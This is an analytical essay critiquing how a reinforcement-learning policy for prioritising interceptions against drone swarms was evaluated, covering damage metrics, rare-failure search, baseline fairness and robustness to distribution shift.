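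Palmas's results table gives total damage as a percentage without explaining it, so it is unclear which definition the table uses. The paper defines total damage as a weighted sum of impacts and doesn't mention division. The project page describes another procedure for training, in which Palmas normalised rewards "across the training buffer", the store of recent experience. The table most likely expresses the damage in each episode as a share of the damage possible in that episode, then averages those shares, since the paper defines the reward that way.

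Every attack contained fifty drones, but some attacks were more dangerous than others. If the drones aimed at random points in the target area and power is scored from 1 to 3, the standard deviation of the possible damage would be about a third of its mean. If every drone aimed at one of the three zones, chosen with equal probability, the standard deviation would be about a tenth of the mean.

If a policy loses a larger share in larger attacks, the average percentage lost per attack is lower than the share of all possible damage that occurs. The difference is the covariance between the percentage lost and attack size, measured as possible damage, divided by the average attack size. If the percentages have a standard deviation of 15 points, attack size has a standard deviation of a third of its mean, and their correlation is 0.5, the difference is about 2.5 points. That is small compared with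 the 11.4-point gap between Palmas's policies, and part of it would cancel if both policies did worse in larger attacks. The problem is more serious in the tail, because losing 40% in a very large attack may do more harm than losing 90% in a small one. A limit in units of actual loss avoids this.

### Searching for rare failures

Random testing becomes slow when failures are very rare, and a bound on their frequency does not show what causes them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied learned policies for keeping a simulated humanoid robot upright. The median policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than were used in training, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

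A policy is weaker early in training and fails more often, so the training records contain many failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network on these records to predict failure from an episode's starting conditions. To test the finished humanoid policy, they drew 10,000 starting poses at random, ran an episode only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the robot fell.

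The search took a median of 33 episodes instead of 110,000 on the humanoid task, and 5 instead of 1,000 on the driving task. In the median case, it was 3,100 times as efficient on the humanoid task and 198 times as efficient on the driving task. The humanoid gain in computing time was smaller, about 61-fold, because training the predictor took 70 minutes.

A search of this kind runs dangerous cases far more often than they would normally arise, so the share of episodes that fail is not the policy's normal failure probability. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure the weight P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the normal probability of starting condition x and Q(x) is its probability in the test. A failure from a condition sampled 100 times as often as normal therefore counts as one hundredth of a failure. Adding up these weights and dividing by the total number of episodes gives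 an estimate of the failure probability that is correct on average. With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid policy's failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

Random testing found no failures in 36 of fifty versions of the humanoid policy saved at different points in training, so it could not rank those 36. A longer test showed that failure rates did not fall steadily during training and that the final version was not the safest. Average reward usually improves fairly steadily, so a researcher who watches only the reward could deploy a less reliable version without noticing.

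The method's weak point is its assumption that the finished policy fails in ways related to earlier failures. If the predictor assigns a low risk to a dangerous condition, the test will rarely include it, and the estimate will often be too low. One precaution is to mix in some ordinary random draws, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does for language models. If a tenth of the episodes are drawn this way, no failure can have a weight above ten. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common search methods cover only some of the possible failures, and that the accuracy of an importance-sampling estimate is hard to judge from a limited number of simulations. It proposes an estimator with an error guarantee for a finite number of runs.

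Recent work has mainly improved the search. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how a whole episode would unfold, whereas earlier methods predicted only its outcome. With the same number of simulator runs, their best combinations found on average 29% more new failures than the strongest alternative on a parking task, 22% more on a humanoid task and 79% more on a driving task. They also reran 4,547 parking episodes recorded during training, this time with the finished policy, and 71 that had failed now succeeded while 20 that had succeeded now failed. Old records can therefore guide a search, but an episode should count as a failure only if the finished policy also fails when it is rerun.

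In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) chose tests without a predictor. They started with the tasks that a person would expect to be hardest, then spread further tests evenly over the remaining possibilities, because a policy can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one. This took less than half the testing effort of random tests.

A drone defence is easier to search than these tasks in one respect, because damage is a matter of degree. A search can look first for attacks that cause damage above 60, then above 70, and so on, as *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* does with increasingly rare failures. Uesato and colleagues could not use such a method because their policies either failed or did not. It also might not work on policy B, whose damage jumps from about 50 to 95 with almost nothing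 in between.

Developers can add the failures they find to the training data, but this may lower average performance. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) showed this trade-off on a small classification problem with two training sets of equal size. The set with more varied critical cases raised accuracy on such cases from 45.4% to 77.2%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary cases from 92.4% to 70.8%. For robots, they keep the original policy and switch to a specially trained one when predicted risk is high.

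### When the average is the right measure

The average is the right measure for a site owner who faces many small attacks, provided that losses add up and the owner can repair the site between attacks. Over 100 independent attacks, A would lose about 5,200 points and B about 4,085, and chance would very rarely reverse that order. Such an owner should choose B and accept an occasional large loss.

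The reply fails if one disaster can end the series. Suppose the site cannot recover from a loss above 90. Under B, it has a 36% chance of surviving 20 attacks and a 0.6% chance of surviving 100, compared with about a 93% chance of surviving 100 under A. In this case, rare large losses matter more as the number of attacks grows, because each attack is another chance of disaster.

Owners between these extremes can still use an average if they first score damage by how serious it is for them. In the invented example, A becomes the better choice if the owner adds a penalty of at least 227 points to any loss above 90. That penalty is over twice the value of everything on the site, which could be reasonable for a hospital's power supply but excessive for a warehouse. Palmas describes stakes closer to the hospital's, warning that poor prioritisation can cause "catastrophic damage to critical assets".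 The owner of a site like that would learn more from the number of episodes above a stated loss than from the average.

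## Whether the hand-written rule is a fair comparison

The 22% reduction in damage is a reduction from what one particular rule let through. A better rule would have made the figure smaller and a worse rule would have made it larger, even with exactly the same learned policy. The measured advantage can be split into two parts:

rule's damage − learned policy's damage = (rule's damage − best simple rule's damage) + (best simple rule's damage − learned policy's damage)

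Only the learned policy's lead over the best simple rule is a benefit of learning. The rest of its lead over the hand-written rule comes from having chosen a weaker rule for the comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, the two parts total 11.4 points, but the study does not show how much each contributes.

Win rates, such as the 85% that Comertler and colleagues report, are even harder to interpret than damage figures, which have a fixed zero and so at least show how much harm remains. A win rate depends on the opponent, and almost any policy would win 85% of its fights against a poor enough one.

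### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both policies should have access to the same information. If only the network receives the direction each effector is pointing, part of its lead may come from that information, which an engineer could also have written the rule to use.

Both policies should also receive similar tuning effort. Palmas tuned the network's settings in a sweep but describes no tuning of the rule. A modest search, trying 200 versions of the rule for 100 episodes each, would have taken 20,000 episodes, or only roughly 7% of the steps used in training. The final test of the rule should use different scenario seeds from the search, as with the network.

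The policies must face the same constraints, and in this study they mostly do. Both chose targets equally often and directed the same effectors. The rule's penalty on drones that are already out of action does the same job as the network's action mask. It is unclear, however, whether the network could hold fire. According to the project page, it chose which drone to target, "if any", and learned to hold fire when a hit was unlikely. But its 200 outputs are exactly four effectors times fifty drones, which leaves none for choosing no target. If the network could hold fire, the rule should have had that option too, because every shot is followed by half a second of recharging.

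The learned policy should be compared with the strongest simple alternative. Palmas lists three kinds of rule that are common in real systems. One targets the closest drone, another favours drones heading for valuable zones, and a third uses distance to impact and zone value to minimise expected loss. The experiment tested only one hand-written rule, but the paper concludes that the learned policy beats "classical heuristic baselines", in the plural.

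The random policy does little to fill this gap. It gives each effector a new random target every tenth of a second, and an effector can turn at most nine degrees in that time. It would do badly even if all the drones were equally dangerous, because the effectors would rarely settle on a target long enough to shoot.

A weak rule can still be the right comparison for some owners. If an owner's installed system always targets the closest drone, they want to know whether a learned policy would do better. But a better rule might be an easier replacement than a neural network, and the owner can find out only if somebody tests such a rule.

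### The rule as printed

Palmas gives the rule as a formula. Leaving out a final rescaling, the score of an active drone i is

w_i = (1/e_i) × Σ_j distance(i, j)/(v_j × r_j)

where e_i is the drone's explosive power on a scale from 1 to 3, v_j is the value of zone j, r_j is its radius, and the sum runs over all three zones. The rule adds 1,000 to the score of any drone that is out of action. This penalty makes sense only if a low score means high priority, which also fits the rest of the formula, since being close and carrying a large payload both lower the score.

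Dividing by value would work well if each drone were scored against a single zone. A drone 20 metres from a valuable zone would get a lower score, and so a higher priority, than one 20 metres from a less valuable zone. Adding the terms for all the zones has the opposite effect, because the term for the least valuable zone has the smallest divisor and dominates the sum.

| Zone value | Radius | Value × radius | Added to the sum per 100 m of distance |
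|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 m | 20 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 30 m | 150 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 20 m | 200 | 0.50 |

Distance from the least valuable zone therefore counts ten times as much as distance from the most valuable one. A drone that flies straight towards the least valuable zone always gains priority, even if it is moving away from both others. Each metre it flies lowers the sum by 0.05 for that zone and raises it by at most 0.012 for the other two.

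In the published coordinates, the zone of value 2 is 50 metres from the zone of value 10 and 100 metres from the zone of value 5, and those two are 67 metres apart. A low-payload drone about to hit the centre of the zone of value 2 scores 0 + 100/150 + 50/200, or 0.92. A high-payload drone about to hit the centre of the zone of value 10 scores (50/20 + 67/150 + 0)/3, or 0.98. The high-payload drone ranks lower, although it threatens 15 times the damage.

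| Zone the drone is about to hit | Payload | Score (lowest has priority) | Damage threatened (zone value × power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 2 | Low | 0.92 | 2 |
| Value 10 | High | 0.98 | 30 |
| Value 10 | Medium | 1.47 | 20 |
| Value 5 | High | 1.78 | 15 |
| Value 10 | Low | 2.95 | 10 |
| Value 5 | Low | 5.34 | 5 |

The rule ranks the least dangerous of the six drones first. It orders the other five correctly for these positions, and the reversal at the top disappears if the low-payload drone is still two metres from the centre of its zone. Other reversals occur at much greater distances. If two drones carry equal payloads, the rule ranks one flying in low from the attackers' side above one at the centre of the most valuable zone once the first is about 37 metres from the centre of the least valuable zone, although the second threatens five times the damage.

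This criticism is based on the printed formula, and the program that ran the 500 episodes may work differently. The formula uses M for the number of zones, while the rest of the paper uses it for the number of effectors, so the formula may quite possibly have been written out wrongly. Taking the smallest of the three terms instead of their sum would fix the problem by giving priority to drones close to valuable zones. Palmas released the rule's code with the paper, and comparing it with the formula would show whether the program has the same problem.

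The project page gives a small hint that the program does follow the formula. It compares the final state of one attack under both policies. The learned policy protected the most valuable zone better, and Palmas comments that the rule fails to make such distinctions. A rule that mostly measures distance from the least valuable zone would tend to fail in this way. One attack is weak evidence, though, and the average damage to each zone over all 500 episodes would be much better.

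### Speed, turning time and changing targets

The formula leaves out the drone's speed and direction. A drone 60 metres from a zone gets the same score whether it is flying at 10 metres per second and needs six seconds to reach the zone, or at 30 and needs two. Direction matters because, on one reading of the paper, only about eleven of the fifty drones are heading for a zone. A rule that projected each flight path forward could spend less time on the rest, although random turning points would make its predictions unreliable until the last stretch of each flight.

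The formula also leaves out the time an effector needs to turn. Effectors can rotate by 90 degrees per second horizontally and 60 vertically, and they recharge while turning. A horizontal turn of up to 45 degrees after a shot doesn't delay the next one, because the turn is over before the weapon has recharged. A half-turn takes two seconds, during which the effector could have fired about four times at drones in front of it.

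The formula gives each drone one score, which is the same for all four effectors, so on its own it would send every effector after the same drone. The project page, but not the paper, mentions an extra step that prevents too many effectors from targeting one drone. It doesn't explain how this step assigns drones to effectors. If the step ignores where the effectors are pointing, two of them could repeatedly swap targets as the ranking changes.

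The rule's ranking of drones may change very often. The simulated sensors misjudge payloads, recognising a medium payload correctly only 40% of the time. Palmas writes that the defender receives noisy observations at each step, which suggests that the simulator draws a new payload estimate ten times a second. If so, the estimate for a typical drone would change from one step to the next about 45% of the time. A change from low to high cuts the drone's score to a third, so the drone could jump up the ranking and drop back a moment later, and an effector could turn back and forth to follow these changes. Averaging the last ten estimates would remove much of this switching, and an engineer who watched a few simulated attacks would probably think of doing so.

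It is hard to tell whether the learned policy had better information than the hand-written rule, because the two descriptions of the policy's inputs seem to disagree. According to the paper, the network receives every drone's position, state and payload class, and every effector's direction and state. That makes 474 numbers for a single moment if each category is a separate input, and the network also receives earlier positions so that it can infer motion. The diagram on the project page shows only 150 inputs, labelled "drones_zones_distance", which are apparently the distances from each of fifty drones to each of three zones.

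If the paper's list is right, the network could take speed and turning time into account, and the rule could not. If the diagram is right, the network may have had less information than the rule, since distances do not reveal payloads. The distances would still give every drone's position, because distances to three ground points that are not in a line fix a position above the ground. The network could then have improved its tracking by always giving each effector the same part of the sky, but a rule could do that too.

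Published allocation methods without learning already address most of these omissions. One, from Pandey and Muniraj's *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026), assigns defending drones to attacking ones. It estimates the time T until each attacker reaches the protected zone and converts this to an urgency of 1/(1 + βT), where β sets how quickly urgency falls as T increases. It then adds terms for distance, the attacker's position in the swarm's communication network and the probability of a breach in the near future, and scales the total by how reliable the sensor estimate is.

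The method also estimates how long each defender would need to reach each attacker, and heavily penalises pairings in which the defender would arrive too late. No two defenders may take the same attacker. A defender changes targets only if the gain exceeds a threshold, and then must wait before changing again.

Pandey and Muniraj report that their defence stopped 85.6% of attackers with imperfect sensing and 99.9% with perfect sensing. These figures can't be compared with Palmas's, because their defenders are drones that fly faster than the attackers and protect a single zone. Their method is also more elaborate than a one-line formula, and adapting it to fixed effectors would take some work. But it shows what a competent engineer can design without training a policy, and a learned policy that beat an adapted version would have passed a much harder test.

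### How much a steadier rule would recover

A rule that kept its target might recover much of the learned policy's lead in tracking time (66.8% against 53.3%), but an effector that does not switch may react too late to a more urgent drone. Pandey and Muniraj point out the drawbacks of both switching and not switching, and the best compromise has to be found by testing.

An experiment could measure how much is recovered. Researchers would add one condition to the published rule: an effector keeps its target until the drone is out of action or another drone's score is better by a set margin. They would choose the margin on one set of scenario seeds, then run the original rule, the steadier rule and the learned policy through the same 500 new attacks. The share of the learned policy's advantage that the steadier rule recovers is

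(original rule's damage − steadier rule's damage)/(original rule's damage − learned policy's damage)

The results could come out in several ways. The figures below are invented and assume that the other two policies repeat their published averages.

| Tracking time under the steadier rule | Damage | Advantage recovered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 43% | 80% | Most of the learned policy's lead came from changing targets less often |
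| 66% | 51% | 10% | The learned policy's lead comes from which drones it chooses |
| 55% | 51% | 10% | The rule loses tracking time for another reason, such as long turns |

The weak correlation between tracking time and damage in Palmas's results does not predict the experiment's outcome. That correlation was calculated across different attacks, and an easy attack can end with little damage however the effectors spend their time. The experiment keeps the attacks the same and changes how often effectors switch, so any change in average damage beyond chance must come from the change in switching.

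The same approach works for the rule's other weaknesses. Researchers could correct the zone weights, replace distance with time to impact, add turning time and smooth the payload estimates, testing each change separately. They should then build a version with all the changes and remove them one at a time (an ablation). Doing both matters because improvements can overlap. Smoother payload estimates and a rule against switching both reduce unnecessary turns, so either may appear to help when added alone but make little difference once the other is in place.

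### How much tuning can do for simple rules

Douglas, Franklin and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Large-Scale Drone Defenses from Small-Team Strategies* how much tuning effort can matter. They hand-wrote some short heuristics for the defending drones and had language models write others. A computer search then chose a heuristic, a starting place and a parameter for each defender in a team. They used no reinforcement learning.

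The search began with small teams of one to eight defenders. A genetic algorithm started from 1,024 random teams, measured how often each one kept every attacker from the target over 128 simulated episodes, and produced new teams by combining and altering the more successful ones. For larger attacks, a second program divided the attackers into groups and gave each group its own team. For example, it might split a fight between eight attackers and ten defenders into five attackers against seven defenders and three against three. The best small teams won each of these smaller fights 95% of the time, so the estimated chance of winning both was 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

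This estimate assumes that the fights do not affect each other. Douglas and colleagues therefore tested the assembled teams in the full simulation and used the results to revise their ratings of the small teams. They also ran the genetic algorithm directly on the large teams as a baseline. The table shows the win rate of the best team found at each stage.

| Attackers | Defenders | Genetic algorithm alone | Assembled from small teams | After revising the ratings |
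|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1% | 52% | 60% |
| 10 | 15 | 33% | 89% | 88% |
| 20 | 30 | 13% | 69% | 66% |
| 30 | 45 | 15% | 53% | 52% |

The columns differ only in the search method. With 20 attackers and 30 defenders, a learned policy that won half the time would have won almost four times as often as the heuristics in the first column, but clearly less often than those in the last. An honest researcher could have reported either result, depending on how hard they searched for a good set of heuristics.

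The breakdown by stage also shows that revising the ratings helped when defenders were scarce, but with one and a half defenders per attacker the results were slightly worse, by a margin that could easily be chance. Douglas and colleagues conclude that the revision improved performance significantly in all scenarios, and readers could not have noticed this error without results for each stage.

Like Palmas's study, this one does not compare a learned policy with tuned heuristics. Douglas and colleagues found no directly comparable baseline in earlier work and compared their method only with random teams and the plain genetic algorithm. Their results show that tuned heuristics can be far better than untuned ones, but not whether a learned policy would beat the tuned ones. In their simulation, the defenders know the exact position of every drone, and the battlefield is flat.

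### Coordination that no simple rule expresses

Advocates of reinforcement learning can reply that even a better hand-written rule would miss the main benefit of training, which is that it may find patterns nobody would think to write down. The best choice for one effector depends on what the other three are doing now and will be free to do in two seconds. Palmas reports several such patterns: intercepting threats early, sharing the work among effectors, and giving up less important zones to protect valuable ones.

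The reply is plausible, and Douglas and colleagues provide some support for it. When they mixed individual defenders' heuristics freely instead of keeping successful small teams together, the results were markedly poor. Some heuristics that looked good alone did harm if too many defenders used them, and some that looked weak were essential when combined with the right others. But good coordination can be easy to write down even when it is hard to find. The successful combinations consisted of simple heuristics, and the search that found them used no neural network. For large teams, the search mostly converged on just two heuristics.

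Palmas's evidence for coordination is a video and a picture of one final state. If the learned policy gave up a less important zone, damage would be higher there and lower in the valuable zones than under a rule that weighs the zones correctly. Comparing the policy with the printed rule would prove little, because that rule tends to favour the least valuable zone.

The most direct demonstration would be for the learned policy to keep its lead after the rule is corrected and given a fair amount of tuning. The size of the remaining lead matters too, and Palmas's simulator could be used to judge it. The drones' paths do not depend on the defence, so a planning program that knew every path in advance could search for a nearly perfect defence against each attack. No real defence could match it, but the average damage it let through would show how much room there was for improvement. If the planner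 let through 38% of the possible damage, the learned policy's 40.7% would be close to the best possible. If it let through 15%, both policies would be missing most of what careful planning could achieve, and the comparison between them would matter less.

Researchers could also try to turn the learned policy into a rule by recording its choices in thousands of attacks, fitting a short formula or a small decision tree to them, and testing the result on new attacks. If several serious attempts performed much worse than the network, that would be good evidence that the network had learned something hard to express simply. If one of them did equally well, training would still have been useful for finding the rule, and the site's owner could install the rule, which an engineer can check line by line.

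## What randomised scenarios vary and what they keep fixed

A learned policy's lead over a well-tuned rule, however large, is measured only on the attacks that one program generates. A scenario distribution is the set of all attacks the simulator can produce, together with the probability of each one. The scenario seed picks an attack from this set. A new seed gives a new attack from the same distribution, so anything the program keeps fixed stays the same however many seeds a researcher uses.

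### What changes from one attack to the next

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* describes one simulator configuration, apparently used for both training and testing.

| New in every attack | The same in every attack |
|---|---|
| Each drone's starting point | The strip where all drones start, 5 metres deep, along one side of the box |
| Each drone's top speed, size and payload | The number of drones (50) and the probability of each speed, size and payload |
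| Each drone's target and flight path | The number, positions and properties of the zones and effectors |
| The individual sensor errors and the outcome of each shot | The typical size of the errors and the chance of a hit at a given miss distance |

Fixing the probabilities limits which attacks the simulator is likely to produce. Each drone has a 10% chance of carrying a high payload. If the simulator draws the payloads independently, an attack contains five such drones on average, and at least half the swarm would carry high payloads in only about one in a trillion attacks. The simulator could produce such an attack, but the roughly 300,000 attacks in training and the 500 in the test almost certainly did not include one.

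Palmas's claim that the policy adapts to new paths, densities and layouts without retraining is best supported for paths, which were new in every episode. Density varied only with how closely the fifty drones happened to bunch together. "Layouts" could mean the arrangement of the attackers, which varied only within one strip, or the layout of the site, which never varied.

A change to the site could be particularly hard for this network. The paper's list of inputs includes the drones and effectors but not the zones, so the network must have learned the zones' positions from the rewards. If the owner moved the most valuable zone, the inputs would stay the same, and the network would go on defending the old position. (If the diagram on the project page is right, the network does receive the distances to the zones, but not their values.) The hand-written rule's formula includes the zones' positions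 and values, so an engineer could update it by entering new numbers. The rule could well beat the learned policy on a new layout.

### How far a new condition lies from training

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy is trained or tested and those in which it is used. The 500 episodes are better evidence about mild shifts than about severe ones.

| New condition | Example for Palmas's policy | Evidence from the 500 episodes |
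|---|---|---|
| A new draw from the same distribution | New paths and payloads, with the usual probabilities | Direct |
| A new value inside the trained range | Drones that fly at 25 m/s, when training used 10, 20 and 30 | Indirect but fairly good |
| A value outside the trained range | Drones that fly at 45 m/s | Weak |
| A factor that the simulator leaves out | An effector that breaks down during the attack | None |

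A network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so a policy that works at 20 and 30 m/s will probably work at 25. At 45 m/s, which is outside the training range, the network has to extrapolate and may fail. If a parameter never changed in training, any other value is also outside the training range.

### Swarms that do not fit the network

A larger swarm raises a more basic problem, because Palmas's network can't accept more than fifty drones. Each drone takes up nine of the 474 inputs listed in the paper, so sixty drones would need 564 inputs, and 240 outputs instead of 200. The network has no weights for the extra inputs and outputs. An engineer could add a step that passes it only the fifty most urgent drones, but that step would be a new, untested part of the policy.

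Smaller swarms are easier to fit into the network's fifty places. For a swarm of thirty, the engineer could mark the other twenty places as drones already out of action. Training episodes often have many places marked this way near the end, but hardly ever at the start of an attack, when all the other drones are still at the edge of the box.

Other designs avoid the size limit. In *QuadSwarm* (Huang, Batra and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for training teams of drones, each drone observes only a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, so the input stays the same size in a team of 8 or 128. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*, project everything around a pursuing drone onto a grid of 120 by 6 cells. They report that one policy works for teams of two, three and four pursuers without retraining. But training had included all of these sizes in turn,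 so the result shows that one network can handle several team sizes, not how well it would perform with five pursuers.

A network that can take a larger swarm as input may still perform poorly with it. *RALLY* (2025), a study of drone navigation, tested policies trained with eight drones on swarms of nine, ten and eleven. An earlier learned method performed substantially worse with the larger swarms, because the drones kept forming the groups they had learned in training and left additional targets uncovered. The study's own method, which uses a language model and includes the maximum group size in its instructions, continued to score highly.

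### The best score over a sample of conditions

Training can make a policy look better than it is, because it selects whatever scores well under the conditions that happened to be sampled. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls this the simulation optimisation bias.

Let J(θ) be the average score of policy θ over the whole distribution of conditions, with higher scores being better, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average over n conditions drawn from that distribution. Then

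E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ)

where E is the average over all possible samples and each maximum is over all policies. To see why, take the policy that is best over the whole distribution. Its score on a sample is correct on average, and the winner on that sample scores at least as much. The simulation optimisation bias is the left side minus the right. The winner's own true value can't exceed the right side, so on average its score overstates its value by at least the bias.

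Suppose half of all attacks use slow drones and half use fast ones, and a policy's score is the percentage of the site's value that survives. One policy scores 80 against slow drones and 40 against fast ones, a second does the reverse, and a third scores 65 against both. Across all attacks, they average 60, 60 and 65. A researcher draws two attacks at random and picks the policy with the best average score on them. Half the time, both attacks use the same type of drone, and the policy that is best against that type wins with 80. Otherwise, there is one attack of each type, and the third policy wins with 65. The winning score therefore averages 72.5, but the winning policies would average only 62.5 across all attacks.

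| Attacks in the sample | Average winning score | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| 100 | 65.0 | 64.9 |

Muratore and colleagues prove that the average winning score never rises as the sample grows. They also use the idea to decide when to stop training. They train a candidate policy on one sample of simulators and several reference policies on other samples, then measure how far the candidate falls short of each reference policy on the simulators used to train that reference policy. They stop training when an upper confidence bound on the average shortfall drops below a chosen threshold. The guarantee is approximate and covers only new simulators from the same distribution. A later review, *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), notes the same restriction and contrasts this measure with one that requires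 trials on a real robot.

For Palmas's policy, the bias from the sample of attacks is probably tiny because training used so many, and a test on new attacks removes it anyway. But the sample includes only one site. If the policy is meant for other sites too, hundreds of thousands of attacks on this one do not reduce the bias from having only one site. The inequality also assumes that the conditions were drawn at random from the wider set. This layout was not, so there is no way to calculate how far the score is off for another site, or in which direction.

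### Equal scores, different policies

Two training runs can produce policies that get the same test score but behave very differently when conditions differ from those in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many solutions that do equally well on data from the training distribution.

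One of their illustrations is a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with D = 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with D = 10 days, so we can't tell the two apart from early case counts. But in the model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 23% in the first case and 40% in the second.

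In a drone simulator where every attack enters from the same side, one network might turn the effectors towards the drones, while another might always keep them facing that side. The two could score the same until a researcher moved the strip where the drones enter.

D'Amour and colleagues measured the effect in image recognition by training 50 networks that differed only in their training seed. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points between networks. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do better on the altered ones. On brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the size of the effect depends on how the images are altered. The networks learned from labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning,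 but the mechanism does not depend on how a network learns.

Large differences between seeds indicate that the training data did not determine the relevant behaviour. If all the networks had failed in the same way, a mismatch between the training data and the task would have been the more likely cause. Researchers can check a defence policy for such differences by running shifted tests on the policies from several training runs.

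### Domain randomisation in training and in testing

Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training, is one way to prepare a policy for shifts. Muratore and colleagues tried it on two laboratory machines: a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre, and a cart that moves to keep a pole upright. They trained some policies on many variations of the simulator and others only on the manufacturer's values. They then tested the policies in simulation, changing one parameter at a time, such as the ball's mass, the friction or the delay before an action takes effect, and running each setting 360 times. The policies trained with randomisation held their performance over a wider range of values. On the real machines, they worked in most cases, whereas those trained only on the manufacturer's values failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with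 the pole.

Researchers can use the same technique to test a finished policy, by running it under many parameter values. The result depends on where the ranges of those values come from. Suppose a team trains a policy on swarms of 40 to 60 drones, then tests it on new swarms of 40 to 60, and it does well throughout. The test confirms that training worked for those sizes. But it doesn't show how the policy would perform if the site later faced 80 drones, because training and testing assumed the same range of swarm sizes.

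X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of simulated tasks for robot arms and mobile robots that keeps training and test conditions strictly apart. The company warns that developers can otherwise tune a policy to fixed seeds or particular scenes. Its best policy succeeded in 53.9% of trials under conditions like those in training and in 34.3% under new ones.

### Changing factors singly and together

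A held-out test uses values or factors that developers kept out of training. *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of defence against a swarm, tries its policy on three attack patterns other than the one used in training and describes a successful response to each. Such demonstrations show that a policy can handle a new pattern, but not how often it will. In one case, a separate step divided the defenders into groups before the policy acted, so that success can't be credited to the policy alone.

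Researchers who work on robot arms have published more detailed figures. Many use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks, and its extension, LIBERO-Plus. According to *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 test cases that vary seven factors: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting state, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise. In *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), the same trained policy succeeded in 99.0% of the original tasks and 82.5% of the altered ones. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a similar fall for another policy, from 96.75% to 80.03%.

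Both falls look moderate because they average over factors with very different effects. The policy in *MachEmbodied-U0* still succeeded 97.6% of the time under altered lighting. For a policy in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), changing only the robot's starting state lowered the success rate by 36.5 percentage points. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested one policy under 22 separate changes, and its success rate ranged from 0% to 93.3%. Training on a factor does not guarantee success with it either. *AgenticRoboRL* lists a policy that trained on LIBERO-Plus and reached 79.6% overall, but only 30.3% in one of the seven categories.

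The overall figure also depends on how many test cases each category contains, and those counts don't reflect how often such changes occur in use. A site owner would do better to look at each factor separately and weight the results by how likely the site is to face each change.

Testing one factor at a time is a sensible start because it shows which change caused a failure. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests seven policies this way at several levels of severity and leaves combined changes to future work. But factors can interact. Li and colleagues found this when they varied an evading drone's speed and the number of obstacles together, with 150 runs for each combination. The table compares their learned policy with one of three hand-written rules.

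| Evader's speed | Obstacles | Rule's success rate | Learned policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 m/s | 9 | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| 1.6 m/s | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.6 m/s | 9 | 54.5% | 95.1% |

Obstacles made the rule worse against a slow evader but much better against a fast one, which Li and colleagues attribute to the obstacles trapping the evader. Anyone who had tested each change separately would have expected the rule to do very badly with both. Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause a failure together.

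The table is weaker evidence that the learned policy works in new conditions. Li and colleagues tuned the rules only for an evader moving at 0.8 m/s, but trained the learned policy in stages that raised both the evader's speed and the number of obstacles. That training probably included some of the faster speeds, none of which were used to tune the rules.

For Palmas's simulator, a researcher might choose six factors, such as the number of drones, the side they enter from and the position of the zones, and two new values for each. Testing the original conditions, each change alone and each pair of changes makes 73 combinations. With 500 attacks for each, that is 36,500 episodes per policy, or roughly 12% of the steps used in training. Testing all 729 combinations would take somewhat more steps than the whole training run. The researcher should also test the rule, updated for each new layout,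 on the same attacks, because the learned policy's lead over it may shrink or reverse even where both do worse.

The new values are held out only until someone uses them for development. If a policy fails with a moved zone and the team retrains it on moved zones, the next test needs zone positions that the team has not used.

### Policies that did transfer to hardware

Roboticists can fairly object that policies trained with broad randomisation have a good record outside the simulator. Besides the balancing machines, Huang and colleagues report that policies trained in their simulator flew real drones, alone and in teams, without further training. Li and colleagues added random errors to the observations during training, then flew two real pursuers against a real evader outdoors, although the drones shared their position estimates and the arena's boundary was virtual. A policy can evidently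 work in conditions its simulator did not reproduce exactly.

These successes depended on choosing suitable ranges, and the real trials showed that the choices were good enough. An engineer can weigh a drone, time its motors and randomise around the measurements, although the simulator may still omit some physical effects. Nobody can measure the size or direction of a future attack, and an opponent may deliberately choose values outside the randomised range.

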